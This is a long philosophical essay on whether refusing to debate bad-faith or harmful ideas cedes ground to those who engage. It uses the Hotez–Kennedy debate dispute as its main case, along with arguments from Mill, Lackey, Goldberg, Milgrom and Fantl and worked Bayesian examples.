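# Whether refusing to engage with a harmful or bad-faith idea hands the argument to those who do

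## The dilemma and the argument that silence cedes ground

People who think an idea is dishonest or harmful to spread can answer it in public or stay out of the discussion. Scientists face this choice with anti-vaccine campaigners, historians with Holocaust deniers, and politicians with commentators who demand a debate on social media. A standard objection to staying out is that the other side will talk anyway, and the people listening will go with whoever is talking. This objection, referred to here as the ceding argument, has no settled name. Part of it concerns what experts owe the public, but most of it consists of factual claims about how ideas and audiences behave, which can be true of some ideas and not others.

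### A debate that did not happen

In June 2023 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer and anti-vaccine campaigner then seeking the Democratic nomination for president, spent three hours on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world. He repeated his claim that routine vaccinations cause autism, according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Offers $100,000 to Leading Vaccine Researcher to Debate RFK Jr*. Two days later Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, posted a link to an article attacking the episode and called Kennedy's remarks nonsense. Rogan offered to give $100,000 to a charity of Hotez's choice if he would debate Kennedy on the show with no time limit.

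Flynn described the rest of the exchange, which took place on Twitter over a weekend, in *Elon Musk and Joe Rogan challenge Covid vaccine scientist to 'debate'* (2023). Hotez replied that Rogan had his phone number and that he was always willing to talk. Rogan called this a non-answer and promised him the largest audience such a discussion had ever had. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, wrote that Hotez was afraid of public debate "because he knows he's wrong". Hotez demanded a $50 million endowment for cheap vaccines and an apology from Kennedy in return, then deleted the post as over the top. Other people added money until the total reached about $2 million. Hotez never agreed to appear on the show with Kennedy, though he kept offering to appear without him.

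Hotez explained himself a few weeks later to the American Medical Association, in the AMA's *Dr. Peter Hotez on the anti-science movement*. He said scientists settle questions by sending papers to reviewers and showing data to critical colleagues, while debate is a tool for politics or philosophy. At the request of the US National Institutes of Health, he had already gone through the autism evidence with Kennedy in several phone calls. The accusation kept changing, from the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to the preservative thimerosal and then to the spacing of doses. Hotez expected that he would always be one false claim behind in a public debate.

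Kennedy's campaign disagreed, telling reporters that people like Hotez ought to defend their views in public and that Americans deserved to hear both sides, according to Fox News' *Peter Hotez says he doesn't want to debate vaccines with Robert Kennedy*. Hotez's allies were divided. The New Republic's *Don’t Debate Robert F. Kennedy Jr* backed him because a joint appearance would legitimise Kennedy's views, but admitted that there were persuasive arguments for going on such a popular show. In The Daily Beast's *Here’s Why Legitimate Scientists Should Debate RFK Jr*, a columnist who agreed with Hotez about vaccines and had been Rogan's guest argued that he should debate, because refusing let Kennedy paint scientists as too frightened to engage. Hotez was not left alone after he refused. Within a day he reported that anti-vaccine activists had stalked him outside his home, and OPB's *Nobel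 Prize-nominated infectious disease doc targeted by anti-vaccine groups after refusing debate* (2023) described a campaign of harassment and threats.

Kennedy became US health secretary in February 2025, but his appointment is poor evidence about the debate. He left the Democratic race, ran as an independent and ended up backing Donald Trump, according to Expansión's *La transformación de Donald Trump también se siente al interior de EU* (2026), which traces his popular support to his campaigns against pesticides and junk food. Trump then nominated him, and the Senate confirmed him by 52 votes to 48, according to TRT World's *RFK Jr. calls USAID a 'sinister propagator of totalitarianism'*. CBS News' *Sen. Bill Cassidy slams RFK Jr. for "series of failures"* reports that the confirmation depended on one senator, who had received what he called serious commitments. The appointment still had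 serious consequences. WLRN's *RFK Jr. made promises to get his job as health secretary* (2026) recounts that he dismissed every member of the government's vaccine advisory panel, and that in January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending seven immunisations for all children.

A debate with Hotez in 2023 might have reduced or increased the following that made Kennedy useful to Trump, depending on how it went. Hotez declined, so we can't know which would have happened. Someone who favours refusing can offer an equally tidy explanation, that exposure on Rogan's show built Kennedy's following and a debate would have given him more exposure.

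### Engaging, refusing, and two kinds of bad idea

Engaging means replying in public to an idea or to the person who holds it, such as through a debate, rebuttal, interview or article. Refusing means choosing not to reply when one could. Removing the other side's speech is a separate act, but people who defend refusal sometimes use evidence about removal to support their case. The classicist Donna Zuckerberg, arguing in Newsday that nobody owes a debate to men who demand one online, mentions a white-nationalist YouTuber whom she ignored and who has since become less prominent. His followers complain that YouTube keeps deleting his channels, so his decline is some evidence about the effect of deletion but very little about the effect of ignoring him.

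By these definitions Hotez did a good deal of engaging. He had written a book against the autism claim, he appeared regularly on television, and the dispute began when he publicly criticised the podcast. He refused only one format with one opponent. In *Do it! On Debating Prominent Skeptics*, Roger Pielke Jr., who writes on science policy, argued that Hotez had already chosen to engage and now had only to decide how, and that criticising Kennedy had obliged him to face Kennedy. Pielke seems right that Hotez was already engaging, but it doesn't follow that Hotez had to face Kennedy. A critic who publishes a rebuttal has given the audience something to check, even if someone then demands a live debate. Zuckerberg thinks a critique can stand on its own. Still, Pielke's point means that "refusal" covers everything from total silence to declining a single invitation, and the argument that refusal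 cedes ground is much stronger against total silence.

Bad faith requires both arguing for a purpose other than the one professed and being unwilling to be corrected, so a stubborn person who believes every word isn't arguing in bad faith. Hotez has accused Kennedy of having another agenda, which would be bad faith, but in Michigan Public's *Dr. Peter Hotez takes the war against science very personally* (2025) he said more loosely that Kennedy is uninterested in the science, can't understand it, or both. Failing to understand isn't dishonest. Shifting accusations are consistent with either bad faith or misunderstanding, and an outsider who hears only the accusations often can't tell which explanation is correct.

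A memetically harmful idea is one thought to do damage when people pass it on, even to refute it. (The term comes from "meme" in Richard Dawkins's original sense, a piece of culture that spreads by copying.) It need not involve dishonesty. A worried parent who sincerely asks other parents whether a vaccine causes autism may leave a dozen people with a new suspicion. A lobbyist, on the other hand, can argue in bad faith for a claim that everyone has already heard, in which case repeating it does no further harm.

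The reasons for refusing differ accordingly, and so do the remedies. An opponent arguing in bad faith can reject correction, use up the time, change the subject and claim victory. A written rebuttal avoids most of these problems because the opponent isn't there. If repeating the idea is itself harmful, a careful article may do as much damage as a shouting match, even when the opponent is honest. The remedy then is to say nothing, or to answer without naming the target, as Zuckerberg does when she withholds her YouTuber's pseudonym.

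The quarrel over Hotez conflated two reasons for refusing to debate. Hotez complained about moving goalposts, which is an objection to bad faith. The broadcaster Mehdi Hasan argued that experts should not debate cranks because it elevates them, which is an objection to giving them attention and standing. Hotez is very unlikely to have thought that merely repeating the autism claim was the danger, since he denied the claim in the title of his book.

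### The premises of the ceding argument

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The idea reaches an audience whatever you do.
2. Someone else will speak if you do not.
3. The audience moves towards those who speak.
4. Your reply would do less harm than your silence.

Premises 1 to 3 establish at most that silence has a price. Only with premise 4 does it follow that you should reply.

If an idea would not otherwise have reached an audience, replying gives it one, while silence helps keep it obscure. The columnist at The Daily Beast accepts this for Holocaust denial, which is marginal enough for historians to ignore, but argues for debating Kennedy on the grounds that anti-vaccine views had long since stopped being marginal. The Daily Beast's *Ignoring Bad Faith Right-Wingers Doesn’t Work Anymore. Debate or Debunk Them* argues more generally that, with so many channels available,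 bad ideas no longer need attention from mainstream outlets to catch on.

An idea backed by a presidential candidate will plausibly reach an audience whether or not anyone replies, but a reply can make that audience larger. Rogan's promise to Hotez of a record audience weakens the case for the debate, because if he was right, Kennedy's claims would have reached more people with Hotez on the show than without him. The case for debating therefore also requires that the extra listeners be few, or that they come away no worse for having heard both speakers, which is much harder to know in advance.

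Whether silence cedes ground depends on who would speak instead. It cedes nothing if nobody else takes up the subject, and little if an able ally does. The argument applies when the other speaker is a rival, or an ally who will argue badly. Kennedy's campaign described such a situation when it said that Rogan had invited him back and that, because no prominent advocate of mRNA vaccines was willing to face him, the show would be "a conversation rather than a debate". But the opponent did not have to be Hotez, whom Rogan had asked to suggest someone better qualified if he could think of one. Danny Bradley, a sceptical activist who wanted the debate to happen, concedes that Hotez may have been the wrong man for it. In *Given his rising influence, the case for debating RFK Jr*, he says he would rather have sent campaigners who argue with anti-vaccine activists every day. The argument mostly does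 not apply to an expert who refuses but finds a capable substitute.

The argument that silence cedes ground assumes that audiences move towards whoever speaks. If they don't, a speaker gains nothing from being unopposed. Audiences may have already made up their minds, as one Fox News medical contributor thought they had about covid vaccines. People who favour engaging usually accept this about committed believers but hope to persuade everyone else. Bradley points out that 55% of Rogan's listeners are vaccinated, which shows that they don't all refuse vaccines. But the figure supports the premise less well than he suggests, because over half the audience had been vaccinated despite listening to someone Bradley himself calls a covid contrarian. Some may have been vaccinated before they heard Rogan on the subject, so the percentage can't show whether he influenced them. Experiments that expose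 people to a science denier with and without a rebuttal are better evidence than listener statistics.

Even if all of this is true, refusing can still be right if replying does more damage than silence. The real disagreement between Hotez and his critics is over whether it does. Hotez has been accused of ignoring the argument that silence cedes ground, but he made it himself when he told the AMA that hospitals create a vacuum by discouraging their doctors from speaking out, and that the Kennedys and Rogans of the world fill it. In the same interview he said that talking with Kennedy about vaccines in public sets the field back. The two statements are consistent so long as something else can fill the vacuum, and he said he was using books, opinion pieces, television and podcasts. The Daily Beast replied that many of Rogan's listeners would never touch Hotez's book or television appearances,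 and that the impression of fear did more damage than anything Kennedy could say in a debate, though nobody measured either kind of damage.

Whether a reply helps probably depends on who gives it. The journalist Farhad Manjoo debated Kennedy on public radio about whether Republicans had stolen the 2004 presidential election. Manjoo now regards the debate as a mistake, because he had to explain where his numbers came from while Kennedy could simply make assertions. Bradley listened to the recording and blames the delivery. Science-Based Medicine (2026), a blog, calls the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's encounter with an anti-vaccine activist disastrous, but admits that the physician Mikhail Varshavski did extremely well against twenty Kennedy supporters in a format built for spectacle. The blog's author, who has argued against such debates for many years, still thinks they are usually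 a bad idea but now thinks science communicators can't avoid them entirely. So "your reply" has to mean the reply that this particular person would give in the format available, because a claim about the best imaginable reply doesn't support the premise.

### What winning means

Anyone who claims that refusing to engage loses the argument has to define losing. People in these disputes mean at least three things by "winning" and often switch between them.

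The usual aim is to persuade the audience, so that afterwards more listeners hold your view or fewer hold your opponent's. Bradley's hope for the fence-sitters is an example. Pielke's aim is related. He thinks the main purpose of a public debate is to build trust in the legitimacy of science, which could happen even if nobody in the audience changed their mind about vaccines that evening.

The two sides also compete to set the terms and vocabulary, meaning which question people take to be open and what they call the parties to it. Kennedy's campaign said that he was eager to debate Hotez or any other representative of "Big Pharma's perspective". Hotez had helped develop a patent-free vaccine for poor countries and says he takes no money from large drug companies, so accepting that description would have conceded something before anyone spoke. Steve Kirsch, a technology entrepreneur who challenges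 vaccine scientists to debates, has proposed a supposedly fair format in which one panel represents "institutional orthodoxy" and the other "independent dissent". Science-Based Medicine recognized these labels as a trick. The New Republic raised a larger worry, that holding the debate at all would present vaccine safety as unsettled. An expert could win over most of the listeners and still help make the question look open. But refusing affects the terms too. Musk described Hotez as "afraid", and Hotez's absence made that description easier to believe.

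Whether a claim is right does not depend on a debate. Paul Offit, a paediatrician who co-invented a rotavirus vaccine, turned down $1 million from Kirsch in December 2025, and had earlier turned down $50,000 from people representing Kennedy. Offit explained in *RFK, Jr.'s cronies offered global vaccine expert Dr. Paul Offit $1 million* (2025) that the strength and reproducibility of the evidence matter, and that what anyone says in a debate does not. His examples are vaccines that did cause harm. In 1998, researchers found that an earlier rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, was a rare cause of bowel obstruction. They published the finding in a medical journal, and other investigators confirmed it. The vaccine left the market ten months after its introduction without anyone having to win a debate.

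Offit is correct about how to find out whether a vaccine is safe. The argument that silence cedes ground does not contradict him, since silence does not make a true claim false, but he does not refute it either. The columnist who wanted Hotez on the show agreed in advance that debates do not decide scientific truth, and thought this irrelevant to whether scientists should take part in them. Offit is talking about what is true, while the columnist is talking about what listeners will come to believe. The difference has practical consequences. When the CDC cut its list of childhood vaccines in January 2026, it was following a White House memorandum, WLRN reports.

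## The case for answering

The evidence for vaccine safety would be just as strong if nobody defended it in public, but fewer people might know why they believe it. This worry is the basis of the classic argument for answering, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that people who never hear a true opinion contested can still repeat it but forget the reasons for it. They hold it as a "dead dogma" and tend to drop it at the first halfway plausible objection. Eventually they can also forget what it means. Mill's example was the ordinary Christian of his day, who sincerely revered the teachings of the New Testament but lived by the customs of his class.

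Mill also thought that listeners had to hear both sides, each from someone who believes it, because a teacher who summarises an opponent's case along with its refutation will rarely give it at full strength. Mill expected open argument to help calmer bystanders, who are much like Bradley's fence-sitter. He conceded that it would not cure committed partisans and often makes them worse.

Mill was arguing against censorship, but part of his reasoning also applies to refusing to engage. Rogan's listeners heard three hours from one side, and it makes little difference to them whether the other side was kept out or chose to stay away. Mill would presumably not have minded who spoke for the other side, since he was content with a devil's advocate where a truth had no real opponents.

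Mill's view on answering opponents changed less than one might expect when they argued in bad faith. Near the end of the chapter, he discusses people who suppress facts and misstate the opposing opinion. He thought this a grave offence, but said that competent people do it all the time in good faith, so outsiders can rarely prove that anyone is being dishonest. On this view, you answer the misstatement without judging the speaker's motive, which works better in print than in a live debate.

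### When silence sounds like agreement

Suppose Charly tells Burcu that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen". Burcu knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody" but says nothing. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, uses this example to explain a theory the philosopher Sanford Goldberg defended in *Conversational Pressure* (2020). Goldberg holds that Charly is entitled to assume Burcu hasn't rejected the claim, unless something about the situation cancels that entitlement. His reason is that conversation is cooperative, and a person who silently disagrees withholds something the others need to know.

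Goldberg gives three versions of the principle. In the weakest, a speaker may assume that a silent listener has not rejected the claim. In the second, the speaker may assume that the listener has accepted it. In the strongest, which applies where everyone is trying to exchange reliable information, the speaker may assume that the listener believes it.

He also makes the factual claim that people do take silence as assent. His evidence includes proverbs in ten languages saying that silence is assent, and organisations that adopt a proposal when nobody objects. The ceding argument depends only on this factual claim. If Rogan's listeners took Hotez's refusal as an admission, the refusal affected their beliefs whether or not they had a right to take it that way.

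Goldberg's theory helps the case that Hotez had a right to refuse. The default doesn't apply if the exchange isn't a cooperative conversation, or if the listener's reasons for keeping quiet outweigh the reason to speak. Goldberg's examples include a stranger on a train who won't stop talking, and cases where objecting would have serious consequences. A public challenge with $2 million attached is hardly a cooperative conversation, and Hotez reported that activists were outside his home within a day.

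Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, thinks Goldberg has the default wrong. People keep quiet because they are shy, tired, distracted, afraid, or saving their credibility for a more important fight, and those around them usually can't tell which. If the exceptions are this common and hard to see, she argues, silence supports no general assumption. Goldberg cites Martin Luther King Jr.'s remark that there comes a time when silence is betrayal. Lackey replies that King was pleading with Americans to speak out about the Vietnam War, and he would have had no need to plead if people who disagreed normally said so.

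Silence can even convey disagreement. Tanesini (2018), in *Eloquent Silences*, gives the example of a political dissident whose silence nobody would take for assent when an interrogator asks for the names of other activists. *Silence, Dissent and Common Ground* (2021) offers a way to reconcile the cases by proposing that listeners judge from the context how cooperative an exchange is, and read silence as assent, suspended judgement or dissent accordingly. If that is right, one refusal can mean different things to different people. Someone who already regarded Kennedy as an enemy of science probably saw contempt in Hotez's refusal, while someone who thought Rogan was offering a fair discussion had more reason to read it as Musk did.

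Musk assumed that a scientist with a good answer would have come and given it, so he treated the refusal as evidence. His reasoning doesn't depend on the etiquette of conversation.

### What an audience can infer from a refusal

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when that inference works. In a hypothetical example, an audience hears a claim, gives it a 50% chance of being false, and then hears no rebuttal from experts. The audience assumes that experts would rebut the claim 90% of the time if it were false and 40% of the time if it were true, since experts make mistakes and also defend their own field.

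The probability that the claim is false and goes unrebutted is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that it is true and goes unrebutted is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Silence therefore had a total probability of 0.35, and the chance that the claim is false, given silence, is

0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 14%.

The audience began undecided and now thinks the claim is very probably true, although it has learned nothing new about the subject. A rebuttal would have changed its view less, leaving it about 69% sure (0.45 / 0.65) that the claim is false, because this audience expects experts to object to many true claims too.

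The result depends heavily on how often the audience expects experts to answer:

| What the audience believes about experts | Chance of rebuttal if the claim is false | Chance of rebuttal if the claim is true | Chance the claim is false, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| They usually answer false claims | 90% | 40% | 14% |
| They may have a policy of never answering this speaker (even odds); otherwise as above | 45% | 20% | 41% |
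| They seldom answer anyone | 30% | 20% | 47% |
| They never answer this speaker | 0% | 0% | 50% |

If experts have announced that they never answer this speaker, and the audience believes them, their silence doesn't indicate whether the speaker is right, because they would have stayed silent either way. Even if the audience only half believes the announcement, it prevents most of the damage their silence would otherwise do.

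Silence therefore does the most harm when it comes from experts who usually answer. In a companion paper, *The Duty to Object*, Lackey (2018) imagines a professor who speaks up whenever anyone accuses a student of lying about sexual harassment. If she says nothing about the next accusation, her silence may mean far more than a colleague's. Lackey also describes a witness who knows that two murder suspects are both innocent but tells the police about only one of them. The police may reasonably conclude that the other man is guilty, so a partial reply can be worse than none.

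By this standard, Hotez handled his refusal poorly. He was known for answering, he told Rogan he was always willing to talk, and he did not explain his objection to debates until weeks later. An audience has less reason to think Offit refuses because he expects to lose, since he has turned down such offers more than once and his objection would apply whether he expected to win or lose.

When experts announce a policy of silence matters. If they announce it just after someone makes a claim they find awkward, a suspicious listener will draw the same conclusion from the policy as from the silence. A policy announced before the claim can't depend on whether the claim is true.

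Even so, a policy that everyone believes only returns the audience to 50%. Silence no longer counts in the claim's favour, but the audience still hears the speaker's arguments unanswered. On a question where little reliable material exists (a data void), those arguments may be all the audience finds.

### Sellers who keep their test results to themselves

Economists have studied much the same inference in markets. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and earns more commission the more the buyer orders. He can conceal any of the data but can't falsify them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising.

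Suppose product quality runs from 1 to 10 and every grade is equally common. If buyers assumed a silent seller's product was average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would gain by publishing the grade. The remaining silent sellers would then average 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. This repeats until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain. Milgrom shows that when communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer ends up assuming that a seller withholds only very unfavourable information, so the seller's best response is to disclose everything.

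An expert who declines to rebut an idea can look like a seller who won't show his test results. Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it leaves beliefs unchanged, whatever they were, and shows that a signal is neutral exactly when it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Announcing a policy helps because a refusal is neutral in this sense if it follows from a policy that the audience believes.

But most of the assumptions behind the result fail in public debate. Replying takes time and can bring harassment. Speakers can make false claims, and few listeners can check them on the spot. The buyer in the model knows that the salesman is withholding data, whereas a podcast listener may not know whether an expert has a rebuttal or has already published one in a book. A reasonable listener therefore can't assume that a silent expert has no rebuttal, since the expert may have no time to reply or may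 have answered before.

A listener who reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would also be skeptical of Kennedy and want to know which studies he had left out. So the inference from Hotez's silence fits a slightly odd listener, one who accepts Kennedy's selection of evidence but reasons shrewdly about why Hotez stayed away. Such people surely exist, since anyone who already distrusts scientists will be suspicious of only one side. But they are probably not the undecided listeners whom supporters of the debate hoped to reach.

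Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether a decision-maker needs to hear from competing parties. One interested party may be enough to bring out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the subject and what the parties want. For less sophisticated or less informed people, even competition between the parties is generally not enough, but it can help much more when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

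That exception is the best support for answering in these models. Most listeners know little immunology, and Kennedy and Hotez wanted them to reach opposite conclusions. But the exception also requires both parties to supply information that the audience can verify. A written exchange with references comes closer to meeting that condition than three hours of talk.

### Who owes the objection

An audience may need a reply even if no particular person has to provide it. Lackey compares the duty to object with the duty to give to charity. Everyone who can afford to give owes something, but they can choose when, how much and to whom. People also stop listening to someone who objects to everything, so Lackey thinks people should choose their objections carefully. For her, the point of objecting is to correct the record, so people can have a duty to object even when nobody in the room is likely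 to accept the correction.

A person's duty to correct a falsehood depends partly on what other people do. If three colleagues hear someone falsely say that the dean is resigning, and any of them could correct it, only one needs to speak, but all three have failed in their duty if nobody does.

The other factor is standing. People with expertise, authority and secure jobs have a stronger duty to object, because others are more likely to listen to them and they have less to lose. One of Lackey's examples is a paediatrician who speaks out about vaccine safety. She supports the point with an experiment by Kevin Munger, who used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist harassment. People rebuked by an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers used significantly fewer racist slurs afterwards. But the experiment measured language, and people may stop using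 a slur without changing their beliefs. It shows that it matters who objects, but it gives little reason to think that a famous scientist can talk people out of a factual error.

A person loses this latitude when no one else can prevent the harm. Lackey gives the example of a cancer researcher at a conference who hears a colleague speak hopefully of a treatment that the researcher has tested for three years and found useless and often harmful. Correcting plenty of errors elsewhere doesn't excuse her from speaking up. Hotez wasn't in her position, since other people could have answered Kennedy.

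But Lackey also denies that doing your fair share is always enough. If two adults see two children drowning, and one adult saves a child while the other does nothing, the rescuer still has to go back for the second child. So Hotez's books and television appearances don't fully excuse him if no one else was going to reach Rogan's listeners. This seems a better version of The Daily Beast's complaint than the charge that he looked frightened. It makes his obligation depend on who else was available, and leaves open how he should have met that obligation.

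### The cost of a reply

A practical objection is that nobody has the time. Anyone can make a false claim in a sentence, but answering it may take a day of reading the literature. This complaint is known as Brandolini's law, although the ratio usually quoted, about ten to one, was a quip and not a measurement. Taken literally, that ratio means a campaigner who spends one day a week making claims creates ten days of work for an opponent who also has a laboratory to run. The work increases when the claims change, as Hotez found when he went through the autism evidence with Kennedy.

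The best response to the objection that answering takes too much time comes from Lackey's view that the duty belongs to a group. She agrees that a duty to correct every falsehood would take up most of a person's waking hours, and concludes that no individual has such a duty. What matters then is how much time each member of the group spends. A profession can easily share ten days' work a week, which would be impossible for one scientist. A good written answer can also be reused, because campaigners take the same claim to one audience after another, and anyone who meets it again can point to the existing reply.

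This works less well against a speaker who keeps changing the claim. Lackey's rule of thumb is that the more a belief resists evidence, the more objections are needed, so the beliefs that cause the most trouble take even more work to answer. Sharing the work also lets everyone assume that a colleague will do it. Lackey says a person's share grows when others keep quiet, but when hospitals discourage their doctors from speaking, as Hotez says many do, that growing share falls to the few who are willing.

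Those few then face the problem Lackey raised about people who object too often. She compares one person who raises 35 objections with 35 people who raise one each, and expects the single objector to be seen as a complainer and taken less seriously. She argues from ordinary experience of workplaces and organisations and offers no data. If she is right, spreading the work around would make the replies more persuasive as well as leaving each person with less to do.

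## The case for refusing

Lackey assumes that falsehoods need correcting and asks who should correct them. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl thinks that someone who knows a claim is false is often right to ignore the arguments for it, even arguments they can't answer. He made this case in his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) and defended it against two critics in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024).

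Fantl's definition of open-mindedness is demanding. You are open-minded toward an argument if you would become less confident in your own view after spending time on the argument, finding each step compelling and finding no flaw. Listening carefully isn't enough. A scholar could study Zeno's arguments that nothing moves all her life without worrying that they might be right, and Fantl wouldn't call her open-minded about them. Ballantyne (2024), one of his critics, suggests a milder definition in *Let Me Think About It More*, on which open-minded people commit only to keep thinking and leave undecided whether they would be persuaded. Fantl replies that a man who would decide whether to rob a bank only after seeing how much money is in the vault is already willing to rob one.

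### From knowing to disregarding

The first step of Fantl's three-step argument is that you can know something controversial, such as that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy, while facing an argument against it that you can't fault. He reasons that surprising evidence counts for more than unsurprising evidence. Stoutenburg, in a review also titled *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads twice in a row, which hardly suggests that it is biased because fair coins often do the same. Clever people with a motive can build arguments that most of us couldn't refute, so meeting one is only weak evidence that we are wrong.

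Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose a layperson and an immunologist are both 95% sure that vaccines don't cause autism, and both read a statistical paper claiming that they do. If vaccines do cause autism, each reader has a 90% chance of finding no flaw in the paper. If they don't, the layperson still has an 80% chance of finding no flaw, but the immunologist has only a 5% chance. Neither finds one. By Bayes' rule, their confidence that vaccines don't cause autism should now be:

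- layperson: (0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 94%
- immunologist: (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 51%

The layperson's view barely changes, while the immunologist no longer knows what to think. Fantl accepts the odd consequence that lacking expertise can make it easier to keep your knowledge.

The second step connects knowledge to action. If you know a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink it, and you don't need any further reason. Fantl takes this principle from other philosophers and doesn't defend it at length.

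The third step is that if an argument is misleading, that is a decisive reason not to let it persuade you. If I tell you I'm ignoring an argument because it is misleading, you might ask how I know that, but not why it matters. Together, the steps imply that you should disregard any argument you know to be misleading. To know that an argument is misleading, you only need to know that its conclusion is false.

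Fantl thinks a layperson who really knows needn't lose any confidence, whereas by the arithmetic the layperson above should drop by about a percentage point. One point hardly matters, but ten equally convincing papers, if they were independent of one another, would bring the layperson down to about 85%. Someone who disregarded each paper in turn would stay at 95%. That is sensible if a campaigner picked out the papers and could have found ten whatever the truth was, but a mistake if ten honest research groups reached the same result separately.

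### The dogmatism paradox

Philosophers credit Gilbert Harman and Saul Kripke with a paradox about knowledge. If you know something, any evidence against it must be misleading, and in Harman's words, "I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading." So once you know something, you can apparently ignore all future evidence against it. Most people find this absurd and look for the mistake. A common answer is that new evidence can destroy knowledge, so by the time you have heard it, you may no longer know the thing that entitled you to ignore it.

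Fantl agrees that knowledge can disappear in this way. A layperson who learns that an expert couldn't find the flaw either may well lose their knowledge. But he thinks knowledge sometimes survives, and in those cases he accepts the conclusion that others reject. The alternative is also unattractive. If being stuck for a reply always destroyed knowledge, people would know very little about controversial subjects, where a skilled opponent could often leave them stuck. Stoutenburg ends his review by saying that readers have to choose between dogmatism and scepticism.

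However, the possibility of losing knowledge is a weak safeguard if you are allowed to avoid the evidence that would make you lose it. Someone who knows today that vaccines are safe could turn off the television before tomorrow's report, on the grounds that any report to the contrary would mislead them.

People can also think they know something when they don't. Ballantyne points out that on controversial subjects, whether anyone knows the answer is usually part of the dispute, and that you can know something without being able to tell that you do. Fantl accepts this but denies that it refutes him. It's true that firing an empty gun is safe, even though someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty may rely on that and kill a person. He says his book isn't a complete guide to behaviour, because it gives no way to tell when you know something.

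This limits how useful Fantl's principle is in a public dispute, because both sides will believe it favours them, so it can't settle which side should listen to the other. Kennedy's followers presumably think they know that vaccines cause autism. If they are wrong, the principle doesn't permit them to ignore Hotez, but they can't tell that from their own point of view.

Fantl does establish the narrower point that "You haven't answered my argument" isn't a sufficient complaint by itself, because a person can know they are right without having an answer. Musk inferred from Hotez's refusal that Hotez knew he was wrong. On Fantl's view, Hotez could have failed to answer Kennedy on the spot and still have known that he was right.

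### Laypeople and the experts they rely on

Ballantyne mainly doubts the layperson's supposed advantage. He agrees that you can read an article by industry-funded scientists who deny that smoking causes cancer, find nothing wrong with it, and still know that smoking causes cancer. But he thinks you still know because you are aware of what the great majority of experts have concluded and who paid for the article. Fantl thinks much less can be enough. In his book he argued that you can sometimes know a claim is true just because it is obvious, so people who find psychic powers obviously unreal can dismiss complicated statistics that seem to support them.

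Ballantyne objects that a sense of the obvious is reliable only when it has been trained on enough of the relevant evidence. Without that training, an amateur who turns out to be right about a technical subject was lucky. He also imagines an amateur who thinks a little longer and reasons that an expert who found no flaw in the argument would have to change their mind at least slightly. The amateur avoids having to do so only because they never became an expert, which seems a poor reason for staying confident.

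Fantl suggests that the amateur could instead reason that the argument was bound to look convincing to someone who doesn't understand the subject, that its conclusion is still false, and that an expert could presumably find the error. He adds that laypeople have excellent grounds for believing many things outside their expertise, such as that the earth goes round the sun.

Fantl's reply seems right for cases like the earth's orbit, but it depends on the presumption that an expert could find the error. That brings him close to Ballantyne, who relied on experts from the start. It also requires some experts to have examined the argument. If every immunologist followed Fantl's advice and disregarded the paper linking vaccines to autism, laypeople would have much less reason to assume that an immunologist could refute it. An individual can safely ignore the argument because somebody else has already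 dealt with it, which is roughly Lackey's point about duties that belong to a group.

### Arguing with a closed mind

You can also argue with people with no intention of changing your own mind. Fantl thinks this can be worthwhile if it persuades the other person or an audience, or helps you understand someone better. But some people in some situations can't achieve any of these, and he thinks they shouldn't engage at all.

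Fantl thinks that if nothing the other person says could change your mind, admitting this is likely to make them feel patronised and stop listening, while hiding it deceives them. His book uses the example of Herb Walters, founder of the Listening Project, an organisation that tries to resolve community disputes. Fantl thinks it was insincere of Walters to ask a man with racist beliefs gentle questions without revealing that he disagreed or why he was asking.

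McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, thinks Fantl exaggerates the problem. She describes a good friend who loses a job, spends months stuck at home on social media, and begins to repeat parts of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of Satan-worshipping paedophiles. McCormick would try to find out what had drawn her friend to these ideas, rather than start with a barrage of facts or show contempt. Nothing the friend says will convert McCormick to QAnon, but she can leave that unsaid without deceiving anyone, just as she can talk to a friend about heroin without pretending to be undecided about its benefits.

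McCormick recognises that this case is more awkward than ordinary tact, because she would be hiding the attitude that would put her friend off. She borrows a test that the philosopher Rae Langton drew from Kant, which says that you treat someone merely as a means if you make it impossible for them to share your goal. It is fine to bake a cake with a friend because she is a much better cook than you, if she knows that and enjoys it, but not if you secretly want the cake to seduce her boyfriend, even if you never lie. McCormick thinks the QAnon believer could share her goal if she described it as helping them regain their autonomy. This seems optimistic, since people who believe a conspiracy theory usually think they have already regained it.

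In his 2024 reply Fantl concedes that you can probably change people's minds this way without problematic deception, especially if they are close friends or have asked for advice. He still thinks it is hard to avoid both deceit and condescension. A friend who thinks they have discovered an amazing truth wants you to go through the websites point by point, not counsel them, and anything less will look like evasion. Fantl compares an estate agent who makes a house smell of cinnamon with one who conceals that the sellers are avowed Nazis. The second is worse because a buyer could reasonably have walked away on learning the truth, and it's equally reasonable not to want a discussion with someone who has no interest in learning from you. Fantl thinks some people have enough charm and empathy to manage it, though he says he never has managed it himself. He adds that even charm is little use on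 the internet, where nobody can hear your tone of voice.

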